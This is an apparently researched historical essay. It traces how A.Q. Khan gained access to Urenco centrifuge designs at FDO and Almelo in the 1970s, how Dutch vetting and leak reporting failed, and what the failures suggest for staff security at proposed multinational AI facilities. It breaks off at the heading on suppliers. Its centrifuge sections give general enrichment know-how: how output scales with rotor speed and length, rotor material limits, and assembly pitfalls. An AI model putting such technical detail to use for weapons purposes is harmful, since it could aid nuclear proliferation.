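# A.Q. Khan's theft of Urenco centrifuge designs and the risk of staff carrying secrets out of shared AI facilities

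## Urenco and the idea of a shared AI cluster

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, went to work in 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor to Urenco, the uranium-enrichment consortium of Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. The job gave him access to the designs of the consortium's gas centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan in 1975, and Pakistan built its enrichment programme on the technology. This is probably the best-known case of an employee carrying secrets out of a project that several states owned together. Some researchers, and lately some governments, want to develop advanced AI in facilities that several states would own, where staff would also know things the owners want to keep secret.

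### Enrichment and the centrifuge

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. Only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, which readily sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and weapons designers want about 90 percent.

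Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to sort them by weight. In a gas centrifuge, operators feed uranium hexafluoride into a thin cylinder that spins in a vacuum, its wall moving at hundreds of metres per second. The spin presses the heavier molecules towards the wall a little more strongly than the lighter ones, so the gas nearer the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Scoops draw off the richer and poorer streams separately. Because the molecules differ in weight by less than 1 percent, one machine achieves very little, so a plant links many of them into a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas on to the next. The hard part is making rotors and bearings that survive such speeds for years, which depends more on metallurgy and precise manufacture than on physics.

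The design of a centrifuge doesn't limit how far uranium can be enriched. To reach weapons grade, an operator adds stages or feeds the product back through the existing ones. Most of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches reactor grade. Natural uranium holds about 139 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and at 4 percent enrichment only 24 of them are left. Measured in separative work, the industry's unit for how much sorting a plant does, reaching reactor grade takes roughly two-thirds of the effort of reaching weapons grade. The Urenco governments first aimed for a capacity of 350 tonnes of separative work a year, enough to fuel about three large reactors or, on a rough calculation, to produce weapons-grade uranium for some sixty bombs a year.

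### The Treaty of Almelo

The three governments signed their treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it took effect on 19 July 1971. The full text is in the UK Government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971). In the preamble, the governments explained that they expected nuclear power to grow rapidly, wanted Europe to have its own supply of reactor fuel, and had each made progress with the centrifuge separately.

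Under Article I each government, or a company it nominated, could take part in the joint enterprises "on a basis of equality of interest" with the others. The Dutch industrial partner was Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, or UCN. The governments also agreed to merge their research and development, and in Article III they promised not to exploit the centrifuge commercially outside the collaboration. Pooling their designs made security a common problem, because a leak in one country could expose the secrets of the other two.

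A Joint Committee supervised the collaboration. Each government had one representative and one vote, and the chair rotated every year. The committee decided on exports of equipment, licences, any transfer of information outside the three countries, and security questions, and it could issue directives that the joint enterprises had to carry out. All its decisions had to be unanimous, so each government held a veto over where the technology went. Although the committee decided security questions, it was not a security service. Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, told the House of Commons in December 1979 that it normally met about four times a year, at the level of officials (Hansard, 1979).

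In Article VI, the governments undertook "jointly and separately" to ensure that no information, equipment or nuclear material from the collaboration would help a non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire nuclear weapons. They defined such a state as one that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This definition covered Pakistan and two of the three signatories. The governments also promised that the joint enterprises would not produce weapons-grade uranium for weapons.

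Article VI listed information first, ahead of equipment and material. For verification, Article VII relied on the inspection system of Euratom (the European atomic energy community), Britain's own measures for accounting for material and equipment, and whatever each state had agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency. These measures did not match the list in Article VI, because an inspector who accounts for uranium by the kilogram cannot detect a copied drawing. The designs themselves were protected by an annex about secrecy.

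### The security rules on paper

Annex II was in force when the subcontractor hired Khan. It required each state to protect the consortium's secrets as it protected its own secrets of the same grade, and "in no case" less strictly than the minimum standards the three states had agreed. Each state named an agency to run the system on its territory. The Joint Committee could call for reports from these agencies whenever it thought them necessary, and this was its main way of checking whether a partner was meeting the standards.

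The rules on visits were quite exact. To enter a restricted area or see classified matter there, a visitor needed a clearance of the right grade in their own state and an accreditation from that state's agency. The accreditation had to arrive in writing beforehand and specify its scope, its duration and the highest grade of secret it covered. The host country's agency then had to be told of each visit and the subjects on which the visitor might see classified matter. Read literally, these rules shut out any visitor from a fourth country, which would have no such agency. But they applied to visitors, and a foreigner already employed by a local subcontractor was not obviously a visitor.

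A separate rule covered such people. In the same speech Lamont said it had been "absolutely clear since the beginning" that nationals of fourth countries could see confidential information only with the Joint Committee's express agreement. Nobody sought that agreement for Khan. Annex II does not state the rule, which probably belonged to the agreed principles and minimum standards that the annex mentions but does not set out. If so, anyone outside the security agencies would have read a text that lacked the provision that mattered most for a Pakistani employee.

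The last paragraph of Annex II concerned leaks. A state that lost another's classified matter had to inform the agency of the state of origin "without delay", and if the matter came out of the joint work, it had to inform the Joint Committee. This duty applied even if the state only reasonably suspected a disclosure. Only the country where the leak happened could investigate and prosecute, but its partners could submit information and had a right to learn the outcome. The arrangement therefore depended on the government with the most reason for embarrassment to report the leak.

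The rules on passing information to others had been stricter before. The *Interim-Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, de Bondsrepubliek Duitsland* (Tractatenblad, 1970) was a stopgap security agreement that the three governments signed on the same day as the main treaty. It lapsed in July 1971, so it never applied to Khan. Under its Article VI, a government could not pass another's information to "any person" without the consent of the government it came from. The main treaty let each party share what it had received for the purposes of the collaboration. On a literal reading, a Dutch official who wanted to show a German design to a subcontractor's employee needed Bonn's consent in 1970, but by 1972 needed it only if the employee was a citizen of a state outside the consortium.

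Vetting is checking a person before and during employment to decide whether to trust them with secrets, and a clearance is the resulting permission. Need-to-know is the rule that a cleared person sees only what their present task requires, which is why the visit notices had to list subjects. Compartmentalization is dividing secrets among groups of staff so that no one person can reach all of them. Later enrichment treaties applied it to whole countries, letting them run centrifuges without access to the design. Secondment is a temporary posting to another organisation while the home employer still employs the person. Khan spent a short period at the Almelo plant on secondment as a translator.

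### What a shared AI cluster would be

Companies train the most capable AI models on many thousands of specialised chips, which run for weeks or months to adjust each model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. A cluster is the installation that houses those chips. A shared AI cluster would be one that several states or organisations own and govern jointly.

The main motive for sharing a cluster is cost, since few countries could keep up alone. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) put the hardware of a leading cluster at about $3 billion in 2025 and projected more than $20 billion by 2028. By their figures, the United States controlled about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Urenco's founders pooled their efforts for a similar reason, as they wanted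 a "competitive position" against larger suppliers.

Some of the planners draw the nuclear comparison themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), which dates from September 2024, covers staff security more fully than the other proposals. It compares a shared cluster to a central enrichment plant, which ships low-enriched fuel to power stations under inspection. The cluster would similarly send trained models to licensed organisations in the member countries, and monitors would check that nobody copied them or retrained them for dangerous uses.

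The United States, its allies and private companies would own the cluster in this plan. Urenco's owners decide unanimously, but Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions here, with the others consulted and free to leave. A lead contractor would probably do much of the work with subcontractors from several participating countries, as in the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led combat aircraft programme. Khan was also working for a subcontractor when he stole Urenco's designs.

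Belfield would put the clusters on American soil and have the US national security community run their physical, cyber and personnel security. Staff might need US citizenship, and might have to disclose their finances and drug habits, ask permission to attend conferences abroad, and work in sealed, windowless rooms. Belfield concedes that this would hurt recruitment and slow research, and ranks an allied project as less secure than a purely national one but more secure than a corporate one. That ranking is a judgement, and it reflects company security as of 2024, when no company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute.

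The paper also has a footnote on Klaus Fuchs, the German-born physicist who passed secrets of the wartime atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. Fuchs was a British citizen, and several of the other atomic spies were Americans. A rule aimed at nationals of outside countries, like the one Lamont described, would have caught none of them. Tam Dalyell, the Labour MP whose speech Lamont was answering in 1979, also mentioned Fuchs, and thought it arguable that Khan had endangered world peace more than all the atomic spies together.

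Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is more tentative, and its author describes it as work in progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation of the 1960s. Its founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, so the three Urenco states would be partners again. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, would do the development under contract.

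The security measures in Forethought's proposal cover the weights and the buildings. Half the data centres would be in the United States, and leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Forethought acknowledges that involving more actors could make information security harder, and asks for "very strong" security, but sets out no rules on vetting. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States would hold alone. Choosing the contractor and releasing weights are among the exceptions, but staff access is not. By default, then, the United States could admit an outside national over every other member's objections, whereas in Urenco a single government could refuse.

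Abecassis and about thirty co-authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, propose a partnership of mid-sized states that leaves out the United States and China. Members would pool computing power, data and researchers in a few core facilities, run by appointed managers under the member states' oversight. To find staff, they want to "call home" scientists who have moved away, and they count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. Because that count covers all other countries, a partnership of a dozen states that recruited from it would be hiring outside nationals from the first day. They note that AI developers rely on trade secrets more than on patents, but they propose no vetting and no rules for staff who leave.

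Two later texts would spread the facility over several sites. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, study distributed training, in which data centres in different places share one training run. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, draw on that work to restate the case for a partnership, after the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model in June 2026. They would start with a small group of countries, and they count Europe's freedom of movement as an advantage because researchers can cross borders easily. That freedom also makes it easy for researchers to leave. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey caution that the newer distributed techniques are unproven at the scale of the largest models. If the techniques work, one training run could have sites in several countries, each perhaps under its own national security agency,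 and the partners would again have a common standard that every state applies for itself.

A European version is already under way. In early December 2026 seven countries launched a non-profit AI laboratory called EFAI in Paris. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports public computing time and 800 million euros of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over 1 billion euros. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, so its founders have a few months to decide whom to hire and what new employees may see.

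## How Khan got access and why warnings failed

Khan saw confidential centrifuge documents without the Joint Committee's agreement, often at his employer's request. "Theft" therefore describes only part of what happened. Some of his access was lawful, at least in the Dutch view, and some came from carelessness. The first clear sign that he wanted secrets for himself dates from mid-1975.

The evidence is patchy because the officials who looked into the affair in 1979 were partly investigating their own ministries, the court file on Khan has disappeared, and Frits Veerman, the colleague who tried to warn about him, gave accounts that changed over the years.

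### The job and the clearance

Khan trained as a metallurgist at Delft. In May 1972 he joined FDO (Fysisch Dynamisch Onderzoekslaboratorium) to study metals. FDO was an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam that belonged to the machinery group VMF-Stork and did centrifuge work for UCN.

In October 1979 the interior minister, Hans Wiegel, explained Khan's clearance to a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. According to the *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten* (1979), Wiegel said that the post had a low level of confidentiality, and that the work involved the centrifuge but did not bring Khan into contact with vital information. The Ministry of Economic Affairs, which was responsible for the project's security, set the grade of the post. The BVD, the domestic security service, then ran a check matched to that grade, in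 this case a simple administrative one, and found nothing against him. It also asked its Belgian counterpart, which had no information to offer. In a Tweede Kamer debate in January 2006, a later interior minister, Johan Remkes, explained that such a check meant only looking a person up in the files.

*The Khan Affair (1972-1979)*, a summary of a file in the British National Archives, gives two conflicting versions of Khan's clearance. In one, it did not go above "restricted", a low grade, and he worked on secret documents because of a misunderstanding. In the other, the Dutch had cleared him up to "secret", and a security officer later had to retire because he had not told the Joint Committee. The lower grade seems more likely because it fits the simple check that Wiegel described, although Wiegel had a motive to play down how much the Dutch had entrusted to Khan. In either version, somebody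 had to ask the Joint Committee before Khan opened the documents, so the difference mattered little to the partners.

The BVD checked Khan for the job as it stood in 1972 and did not look at him again until 1975, after he had aroused suspicion. The check covered only whether he was a risk to Dutch secrets in general, not whether a citizen of Pakistan should learn how to enrich uranium. According to the British file, officials assumed that anyone with a clearance could see this kind of material, and they may not have thought of Pakistan as a risk at all. Pakistan's rival India first tested a nuclear device in May 1974, two years after FDO hired Khan.

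FDO's security may have been lax before Khan arrived. Kernenergie in Nederland, an online chronology of the Dutch nuclear industry, mentions a 1987 disclosure that two Czechoslovak trainees might have had access to all the secret centrifuge research from 1968 onwards.

### Translating for Urenco

Khan gained wider access because he could translate. In the autumn of 1974 he went to the enrichment plant at Almelo, where UCN planned to produce a German centrifuge and needed a translation of the details. He translated there for 16 days according to the British file, while Wiegel told the committee it was two weeks and Tam Dalyell asked in the Commons about a ten-day visit. All three figures could describe the same posting, since two weeks contain ten working days and 16 days is only slightly longer. According to Hansard, Dalyell had also heard a different reason for the visit, that the plant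 invited Khan as someone who knew about hydrogen corrosion.

Need-to-know rules are hard to apply to a translator. FDO could limit a metallurgist to questions about metals, but a translator has to read the whole document. The documents Khan translated also contained a German design, and nobody had told the Germans about him.

He also spent some days in a part of the Almelo site called the "brain box". According to the British file, he had access to the production facilities and someone saw him in that area with a writing pad, though that proves little in a place full of engineers.

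The work that Khan took home is better documented. In January 2005 the Dutch radio programme Argos obtained a secret July 1979 report by government investigators, which VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005) quotes at length. FDO needed English versions of reports on how to manufacture certain parts. Khan offered, unprompted, to have his wife translate them, and he took the reports home. They were classified from *dienstgeheim*, roughly "restricted", up to confidential. FDO's head of personnel, who was also its security inspector, afterwards had to list what Khan or his wife had translated.

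The investigators concluded that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO. Three months later the minister, Wiegel, told the committee that Khan's job had not given him access to vital information. Both may have been right if Wiegel meant the job itself and the investigators meant what Khan had made of it, but anyone who heard only Wiegel would have thought the case much less serious. Khan denied at the time that he had passed the documents to Pakistan.

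Up to this point, FDO and UCN had given Khan access to what he saw. *The Khan Affair (1972-1979)* holds the Netherlands in good part responsible, a view its author, who had earlier written simply that Khan stole the technology, reached after reading the British file. This is convincing for the Almelo posting, which Khan's superiors arranged, but less so for the translations at home, which were his idea.

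### From access to theft

Nobody knows exactly when Khan began collecting information for Pakistan. According to the summary of the British file, there were no grounds to believe that he was doing so between 1972 and 1974, and India's nuclear test in 1974 would understandably have set him thinking. The timing fits, since he was posted to Almelo a few months after the test. But the absence of suspicion in those years proves little, because the BVD was not watching him. Dalyell hinted at an earlier start. He had heard that Khan began by writing letters as the research student of a professor in Belgium, asking for information and easily getting sensitive answers. Dalyell did not claim to be certain of this, and he also believed that Khan had come to Europe as a genuine student and that somebody had persuaded him to spy in the mid-1970s.

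The first specific act appears in the testimony of Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO. The Ministerie van BZK's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo by lawyers at the Dutch interior ministry, summarizes what he told officials in September 1976. He said that in the middle of 1975 Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's house. An employee who translates reports at home with his employer's permission at worst shares in its carelessness, but it is hard to explain why he would want photographs of drawings he had there unless he was making copies. Veerman is the only source for the conversation, but Khan made a similar request by letter two years later, and Veerman kept the letter.

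In 1975 officials also noticed that Khan was taking a particular interest in parts of the centrifuge project, and a security official at Economic Affairs had him taken off it. The BVD then investigated him a second time and, according to Wiegel, could not establish that he had got hold of vital information. The inquiry seems to have been thin. Wiegel said the fortnight at Almelo had come to light since, so the BVD apparently did not know in 1975 that Khan had translated details of the German machine the year before. According to a handwritten list of his assignments, which VPRO also quotes, from 1975 he arranged translations of reports on the most advanced centrifuge type. He must have got that work either shortly before his removal or in spite of it.

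Soon afterwards Khan went on leave to Pakistan and did not come back. Sources disagree on the year he left. Lamont, answering Dalyell, said 1975, and the Dutch investigators' account points to around December of that year. Piet Hein Donner, the justice minister in 2006, told the Tweede Kamer that Khan left in 1976. Most likely, Khan flew out at the end of 1975 but remained an FDO employee until March 1976, when VPRO says his employment ended. From Pakistan he kept asking people at Urenco and its contractors for centrifuge information, sometimes through intermediaries.

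### Veerman's warnings

Veerman's first warnings were anonymous. In 1975 he phoned FDO's parent company and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. He noticed no reaction, so he phoned again. The lawyers at the Ministerie van BZK treat both calls as established, but they could not find out whether Veerman named Khan. In 1976, in his supervisor's car, he said he was surprised that a foreign colleague came into contact with information about enrichment equipment, when he himself had needed a security check for it. He kept this vague because he knew that Khan and the supervisor got on well.

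Veerman spoke plainly in September 1976. By then it was clear that Khan would not return, and the parent company's directors called Veerman in, with a BVD officer present. He described the request for photographs and a visit to Khan's house in mid-1976. *Beslissing inzake de klacht*, a ruling by the CTIVD, which oversees the Dutch intelligence services, gives details from the BVD's papers. Khan's brother and an acquaintance asked Veerman how to set a camera, and he gathered that they were interested in the centrifuge project. They also offered him a free trip to Pakistan. He told the BVD that he had not accepted and had informed his superiors. The BVD had a note about this dated 20 September, but someone who went through the file in 1984 found no proper report of the interview.

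The working group that investigated the affair in 1979 dated Veerman's first warning to September 1976, about nine months after Khan had left. Veerman told the Hilversum police in June 1980 that he had alerted his superiors while Khan still worked at FDO. His claim is partly right if the anonymous calls count, although they went to the parent company, not his superiors. The remark in the car would also count if he made it before March 1976, while Khan was still formally an employee.

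In mid-1977 Khan wrote to Veerman and asked him to photograph things that were state secrets. Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. According to his account, which the BVD recorded two years later, a director asked him several times to hand it over, said it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got it, and suggested burning it. Veerman refused. On 7 October 1977 FDO applied for a permit to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, advancing technology and a worsening economy. He lost his job on 1 July 1978.

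In 1986 the Dutch national ombudsman decided that Veerman's dismissal had no direct connection with what he had told the BVD. In 2020 the Huis voor Klokkenluiders, the Dutch authority for whistleblowers, found it plausible that FDO had dismissed him because of his warnings. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the ombudsman was judging the BVD's conduct and the Huis was judging the employer's. FDO applied for the permit only three or four months after its managers saw the letter, which supports the Huis's finding.

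Veerman's later memories call for some caution. He spoke of about thirty interviews with the BVD and the police, while the CTIVD found records of three meetings with the BVD, along with a number of telephone calls and letters. In one of these, from July 1979, Veerman asked whether the service had a vacancy for a photographer. But the BVD's note, Khan's letter and the application to dismiss Veerman, all written at the time, support the core of his story.

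It is harder to judge what the warnings could have achieved. Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about the case, considers it debatable whether the Netherlands could have stopped Khan by taking Veerman seriously, but thinks better intelligence work by the BVD might have stopped him. Khan was out of reach by September 1976, but the 1975 calls probably came while he was still in Amsterdam. That year the company had an anonymous tip about a foreign employee and the government had its own doubts about Khan, but apparently nobody connected the two.

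### Four years without a word to the partners

The treaty required governments to report a leak once they reasonably suspected one. The Dutch had grounds for suspicion in 1975, when they took Khan off the project, and a named witness in September 1976. They did not tell Britain and West Germany until 1979, and then only because the story was already public.

At the end of March 1979 a news report, apparently by German television, revealed Dutch involvement in Pakistan's centrifuge project. In April the British asked for a full account. At the Joint Committee's meeting on 16 June the Dutch representatives announced an internal investigation and gave some interim findings, which British ministers had not heard before. The full report reached London in October, in confidence. Lamont told the Commons in December that Britain had asked the Dutch why they had not informed it and had "received no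 satisfactory explanation". Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, complained to her Dutch counterpart, Dries van Agt, on 6 December. Hansard (1980) records that she told the House in March 1980 that she had not discussed the affair with the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt.

Dalyell admitted he was only guessing when he suggested that people in the Netherlands had found the matter too embarrassing to reveal, in a country where governments could fall over nuclear policy. Donner argued in 2006 that prosecutors could not act on suspicion alone, and that hard evidence came only in 1979, when Pakistan's enrichment project came to light. This is a reasonable account of why nobody prosecuted Khan earlier, but it does not excuse the silence, because the treaty set a much lower threshold for telling the partners than Dutch law set for a prosecution. Officials may instead have been waiting for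 proof of a crime, and never asked whether they already had enough to report.

Divided responsibility probably made this easier. Economic Affairs was responsible for the project's security, the interior ministry was responsible only for the quality of the vetting, and Veerman's employer had seen Khan's letter. When Wiegel explained the division between the ministries, committee members objected that they could not find it in the royal decree on the security services. He replied that it was in a 1949 instruction from the prime minister.

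Dalyell thought the silence had done real harm. He argued that if Britain had known about Khan, it would have understood sooner why Pakistan wanted specialised inverters, which supply high-frequency current to centrifuges. In September 1979 the Joint Committee decided that the security rules were adequate in principle and that the problem was how they were applied. It asked all three countries to report regularly on whether they were applying the rules.

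### The Bos report

The Dutch inquiry moved fast once it began. An interdepartmental working group met on 30 March 1979, two or three days after the news broke. In June it appointed a team of investigators, who interviewed 25 people between 19 June and 9 July. They missed at least one obvious witness, Khan's wife, who had helped with the translations. According to minutes of the BVD (1979), officials wanted to interview her but found that she had already left. The working group finished its own report, which the Dutch call the Bos report, on 4 October.

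The Dutch parliament received an adapted version of the working group's report on 29 February 1980, and by May an English translation was in the Commons library, as Lamont told MPs (Hansard, 1980). In it, the working group said it could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret centrifuge data or passed them to a foreign power, but found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him. These findings are compatible because the working group had no access to Pakistan and could not see what Khan had done with the knowledge. The public version did not mention the most advanced centrifuge, although the investigators knew Khan had worked on it.

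The parliamentary committee had disliked the arrangement from the start. It complained that civil servants were now tracing mistakes made by civil servants, and that the government should have appointed independent outsiders at once. The objection was sound, but two of the committee's four members were not outsiders either. The chairman, Joop den Uyl, had been prime minister when Khan left, and Ruud Lubbers had been the minister of economic affairs, whose department was in charge of protecting the project.

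The Bos report stayed secret for 26 years. After Argos broadcast its findings in January 2005, the MP Farah Karimi asked the government to give parliament the reports. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2005), dated 1 November, replied to two reminders from the lower house. On 22 December the government published the text with names blacked out, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*. Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the economics minister, told parliament that the suppliers and centrifuge parts in the original amounted to a shopping list for anyone who wanted to build a plant. That is a good reason to black out company names, but it does not justify having let parliament believe in 1980 that the question of the newest machine did not arise.

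The annexes to Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB*, a collection of papers released under the freedom of information law, include Khan's application to the aircraft maker Fokker, letters to former colleagues, and a letter in which FDO recommended him.

### The trial and the missing file

In February 1981 the justice authorities announced a criminal investigation. They issued no arrest warrant, saying they could not get Khan extradited anyway. On 14 November 1983 a court in Amsterdam sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for attempting to obtain secret centrifuge data. The verdict did not establish that he had taken anything, though he is remembered for theft. FDO was also charged, but was acquitted in November 1984.

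Khan appealed and won in 1985 on procedural grounds, because the summons had gone to an address where he was not living and it was unclear whether he had received it. Donner stressed in 2006 that the appeal judges had left the substance of the verdict alone. In June 1986 the prosecutors decided against a new trial because the events were too long ago. Donner added that Pakistan would not have extradited Khan and that a second summons might have gone astray like the first.

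Krista van Velzen, a Socialist MP, countered this argument by pointing out that Khan kept coming back. The Netherlands had declared him an unwanted person, but according to Kernenergie in Nederland it officially let him in at least three times on humanitarian grounds, and he also came without permission. In December 1988 the police arrested and expelled him, so the state could presumably have handed him a summons.

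Historians can't check the reasoning behind these decisions, because the court file is gone. Two of the judges who had tried Khan asked to see it in early 2004, and nobody could find it. Donner learned of this in early 2005, but parliament did not hear until the autumn. The national archives inspectorate thought it plausible that the court had destroyed the file under the normal rules, but could not rule out that someone had borrowed it and never returned it. Donner thought the file had probably been destroyed routinely in the 1990s, under rules that dated from 1937. He admitted that no record of the destruction existed, but the courts had not kept such records for other files either. Only the record of the hearing and the verdict survive in the archive. The missing papers presumably included Veerman's testimony of February 1983, for which only his summons remains.

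### Lubbers's claim about the CIA

In 2005 Ruud Lubbers, Dutch prime minister from 1982 to 1994, suggested that Khan had got away because the CIA wanted the Dutch to let him go, so that it could follow him and find out what Pakistan was doing.

Very little direct evidence supports this. Van Velzen told parliament that she had heard former CIA employees describe American involvement, but did not name them. Remkes replied that the Dutch security service knew of no such request. When Karimi asked whether the BVD had ever been in contact with the CIA about Khan, Remkes said only that he did not rule out contacts with "foreign sister services". His answer neither confirms nor refutes the claim, since a government that never discusses its intelligence partners would have given the same answer either way.

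Donner was more dismissive. After reading the transcript of the interview, he argued that Lubbers had only speculated that such a thing could have happened. He added that Lubbers had been economics minister in the 1970s, that intelligence services did not call on ministers of that sort, and that the criminal case was already running when Lubbers was prime minister, after 1982. The point about the transcript is strong, but the other two are weaker. Economic Affairs was the ministry in charge of protecting the centrifuge, and by Donner's own account one of its officials had Khan removed from the work in 1975, so its minister was better placed than most to hear if the Americans took an interest. And the prosecutors dropped the case in 1986, when Lubbers had been prime minister for more than three years.

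The remaining evidence is one man's recollection from thirty years later, which may be only conjecture and which no document supports. The events of 1975 can be explained without the CIA. The BVD had made a superficial inquiry that missed the Almelo posting, prosecutors had no usable evidence, and Khan was going on leave. American involvement remains possible, but the claim is too weak to support any conclusion about how the Dutch system worked.

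### The rules broken

Most of the rules that should have stopped Khan were already in force, either in the treaty or in ordinary security practice. The breaches fall into six groups:

- Outside nationals needed the Joint Committee's agreement. Nobody in the Netherlands asked for it, either when FDO hired Khan in 1972 or when he went to Almelo in 1974.
- Staff could handle only documents within their clearance. If Khan's clearance stopped at "restricted", as one page of the British file has it, his work on secret documents broke this rule. If the Dutch had cleared him to "secret", it did not.
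- Staff could see only what their task required. FDO had hired Khan to study metals, and he ended up with access to the production facilities at Almelo and days in the brain box.
- Each state had to meet the agreed minimum standards of protection. FDO let Khan take home reports with grades up to confidential, for his wife to translate.
- Khan himself had a duty to keep the secrets he learned. By Veerman's account he asked a colleague in mid-1975 to photograph drawings at his house, and in 1977 he asked again by letter.
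- A state that suspected a leak had to tell its partners. The Dutch took Khan off the project in 1975 and heard Veerman's statement in September 1976, and the Joint Committee got its first report in June 1979.

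## What Khan took and how much it helped Pakistan

Khan had seen most of the centrifuge work at FDO by the time he left Amsterdam, but a person who has read a design can still be years away from building a working machine. He could have taken home drawings, the skill to build from them, and the names of the firms that made the parts. The evidence for each is different, and so is how useful each could be to Pakistan.

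Centrifuge drawings are codified knowledge, and the skill of building centrifuges is know-how. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) takes its definitions of these terms from Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie. Codified knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it without meeting, as they can with an AI model's weights. Know-how is unwritten, and perhaps can't be written down, so it passes best in person. The paper gives an example from Iran, where engineers had everything they needed to build centrifuges, but many of the machines lost their balance and "turned to powder", as the head of the country's atomic energy agency put it. The engineers eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands. A drop of sweat is enough to wreck a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more, and apparently nobody had told the technicians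 to wear gloves.

### The drawings

A centrifuge's separating output depends mainly on its wall speed and its length. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, explain that the theoretical maximum is proportional to the length and to the fourth power of the speed, though in practice output grows with something closer to the square of the speed. At that rate, a rotor that spins 40 percent faster does about twice the work. The maximum speed is roughly the square root of the ratio of the wall material's tensile strength to its density, so designers want a material that is both strong and light.

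A longer rotor is also harder to bring up to speed. Rotors have natural bending frequencies, and a rotor that lingers at one of them will shake itself apart. A short, subcritical rotor can run below the lowest of these frequencies, but a long, supercritical one has to accelerate through them. Designers can manage this by building the long rotor from several shorter tubes joined with flexible bellows, which damp the vibration but are hard to make.

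Most accounts agree that Khan took material on three designs, the Dutch CNOR and SNOR and the German G-2. The G-2 was most likely the machine whose details he translated at Almelo. Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, had aluminium rotor tubes joined by bellows. *Slebos Bottom Bearing Preforms* (Lewis, 2006) follows the reporting of Mark Hibbs, a journalist at the trade newsletter Nuclear Fuel, who traced the P-1 to the CNOR, with some features of the SNOR. Pakistan gave up on the CNOR around 1985 and moved to the G-2, the basis of its second centrifuge, the P-2. The P-2 had rotor tubes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy.

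The dispute is about a fourth design, the 4-M, which was the most modern Dutch machine in 1979. Khan's access to it is well documented. Besides the translations, VPRO Argos listed assignments that included 4-M research on particular metals and the drive. He also worked on explosive welding, a way of joining the pipes that connect the machines in a cascade.

It is less clear whether any of this reached the P-1. Stop Wapenhandel's *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005) recounts a January 2005 Nuclear Fuel report that experts saw a resemblance between the P-1 and the 4-M, for instance in the rotor's four segments. A year later Hibbs reported on bearing parts that matched the CNOR exactly. Both reports could be right, because Khan's engineers may have started from the CNOR and improved it with what he remembered or had copied from the 4-M. But engineers working on successive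 designs in the same country would reuse ideas anyway, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a second theft.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) added to the confusion in its February 2004 report on Libya, which equated the P-1 with the G-1, an older and simpler German machine. An official who worked on both the Libyan and Iranian investigations told Nuclear Fuel that this was a mistake and that the P-1's "finger prints" were Dutch.

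Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, calls the stolen drawings incomplete and inaccurate, and adds that Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it. That fits the CNOR, but it can't be true of everything he saw, since UCN was preparing to produce the German machine at Almelo when it asked him to translate, and the Dutch were still developing the 4-M. Khan seems to have had access to the current designs but to have built an old one first, perhaps because he had the most documents on it or because Pakistan could hope to make it.

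### The know-how

Khan was a metallurgist who had worked on centrifuge materials for over three years. That experience was useful because a centrifuge's performance is limited mostly by its materials. He knew about certain metals and welds, but he had not designed a rotor, and he had spent only about two weeks at a working plant, as a translator.

Montgomery argues that the drawings gave dimensions and tolerances but not the designers' reasons for choosing them. Without those reasons, an engineer can't tell which materials can be substituted or which tolerances can be loosened without harm, and so has to copy everything exactly or experiment.

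The Dutch court convicted Khan over two letters in which he asked a former colleague for details of particular components. These requests suggest that he knew the instructions he had taken home were incomplete. His old employer, FDO, may also have helped Pakistan. One annex to the Bos report, in the papers that Stop Wapenhandel published, is a summary of FDO's own deals with Pakistan.

### The suppliers

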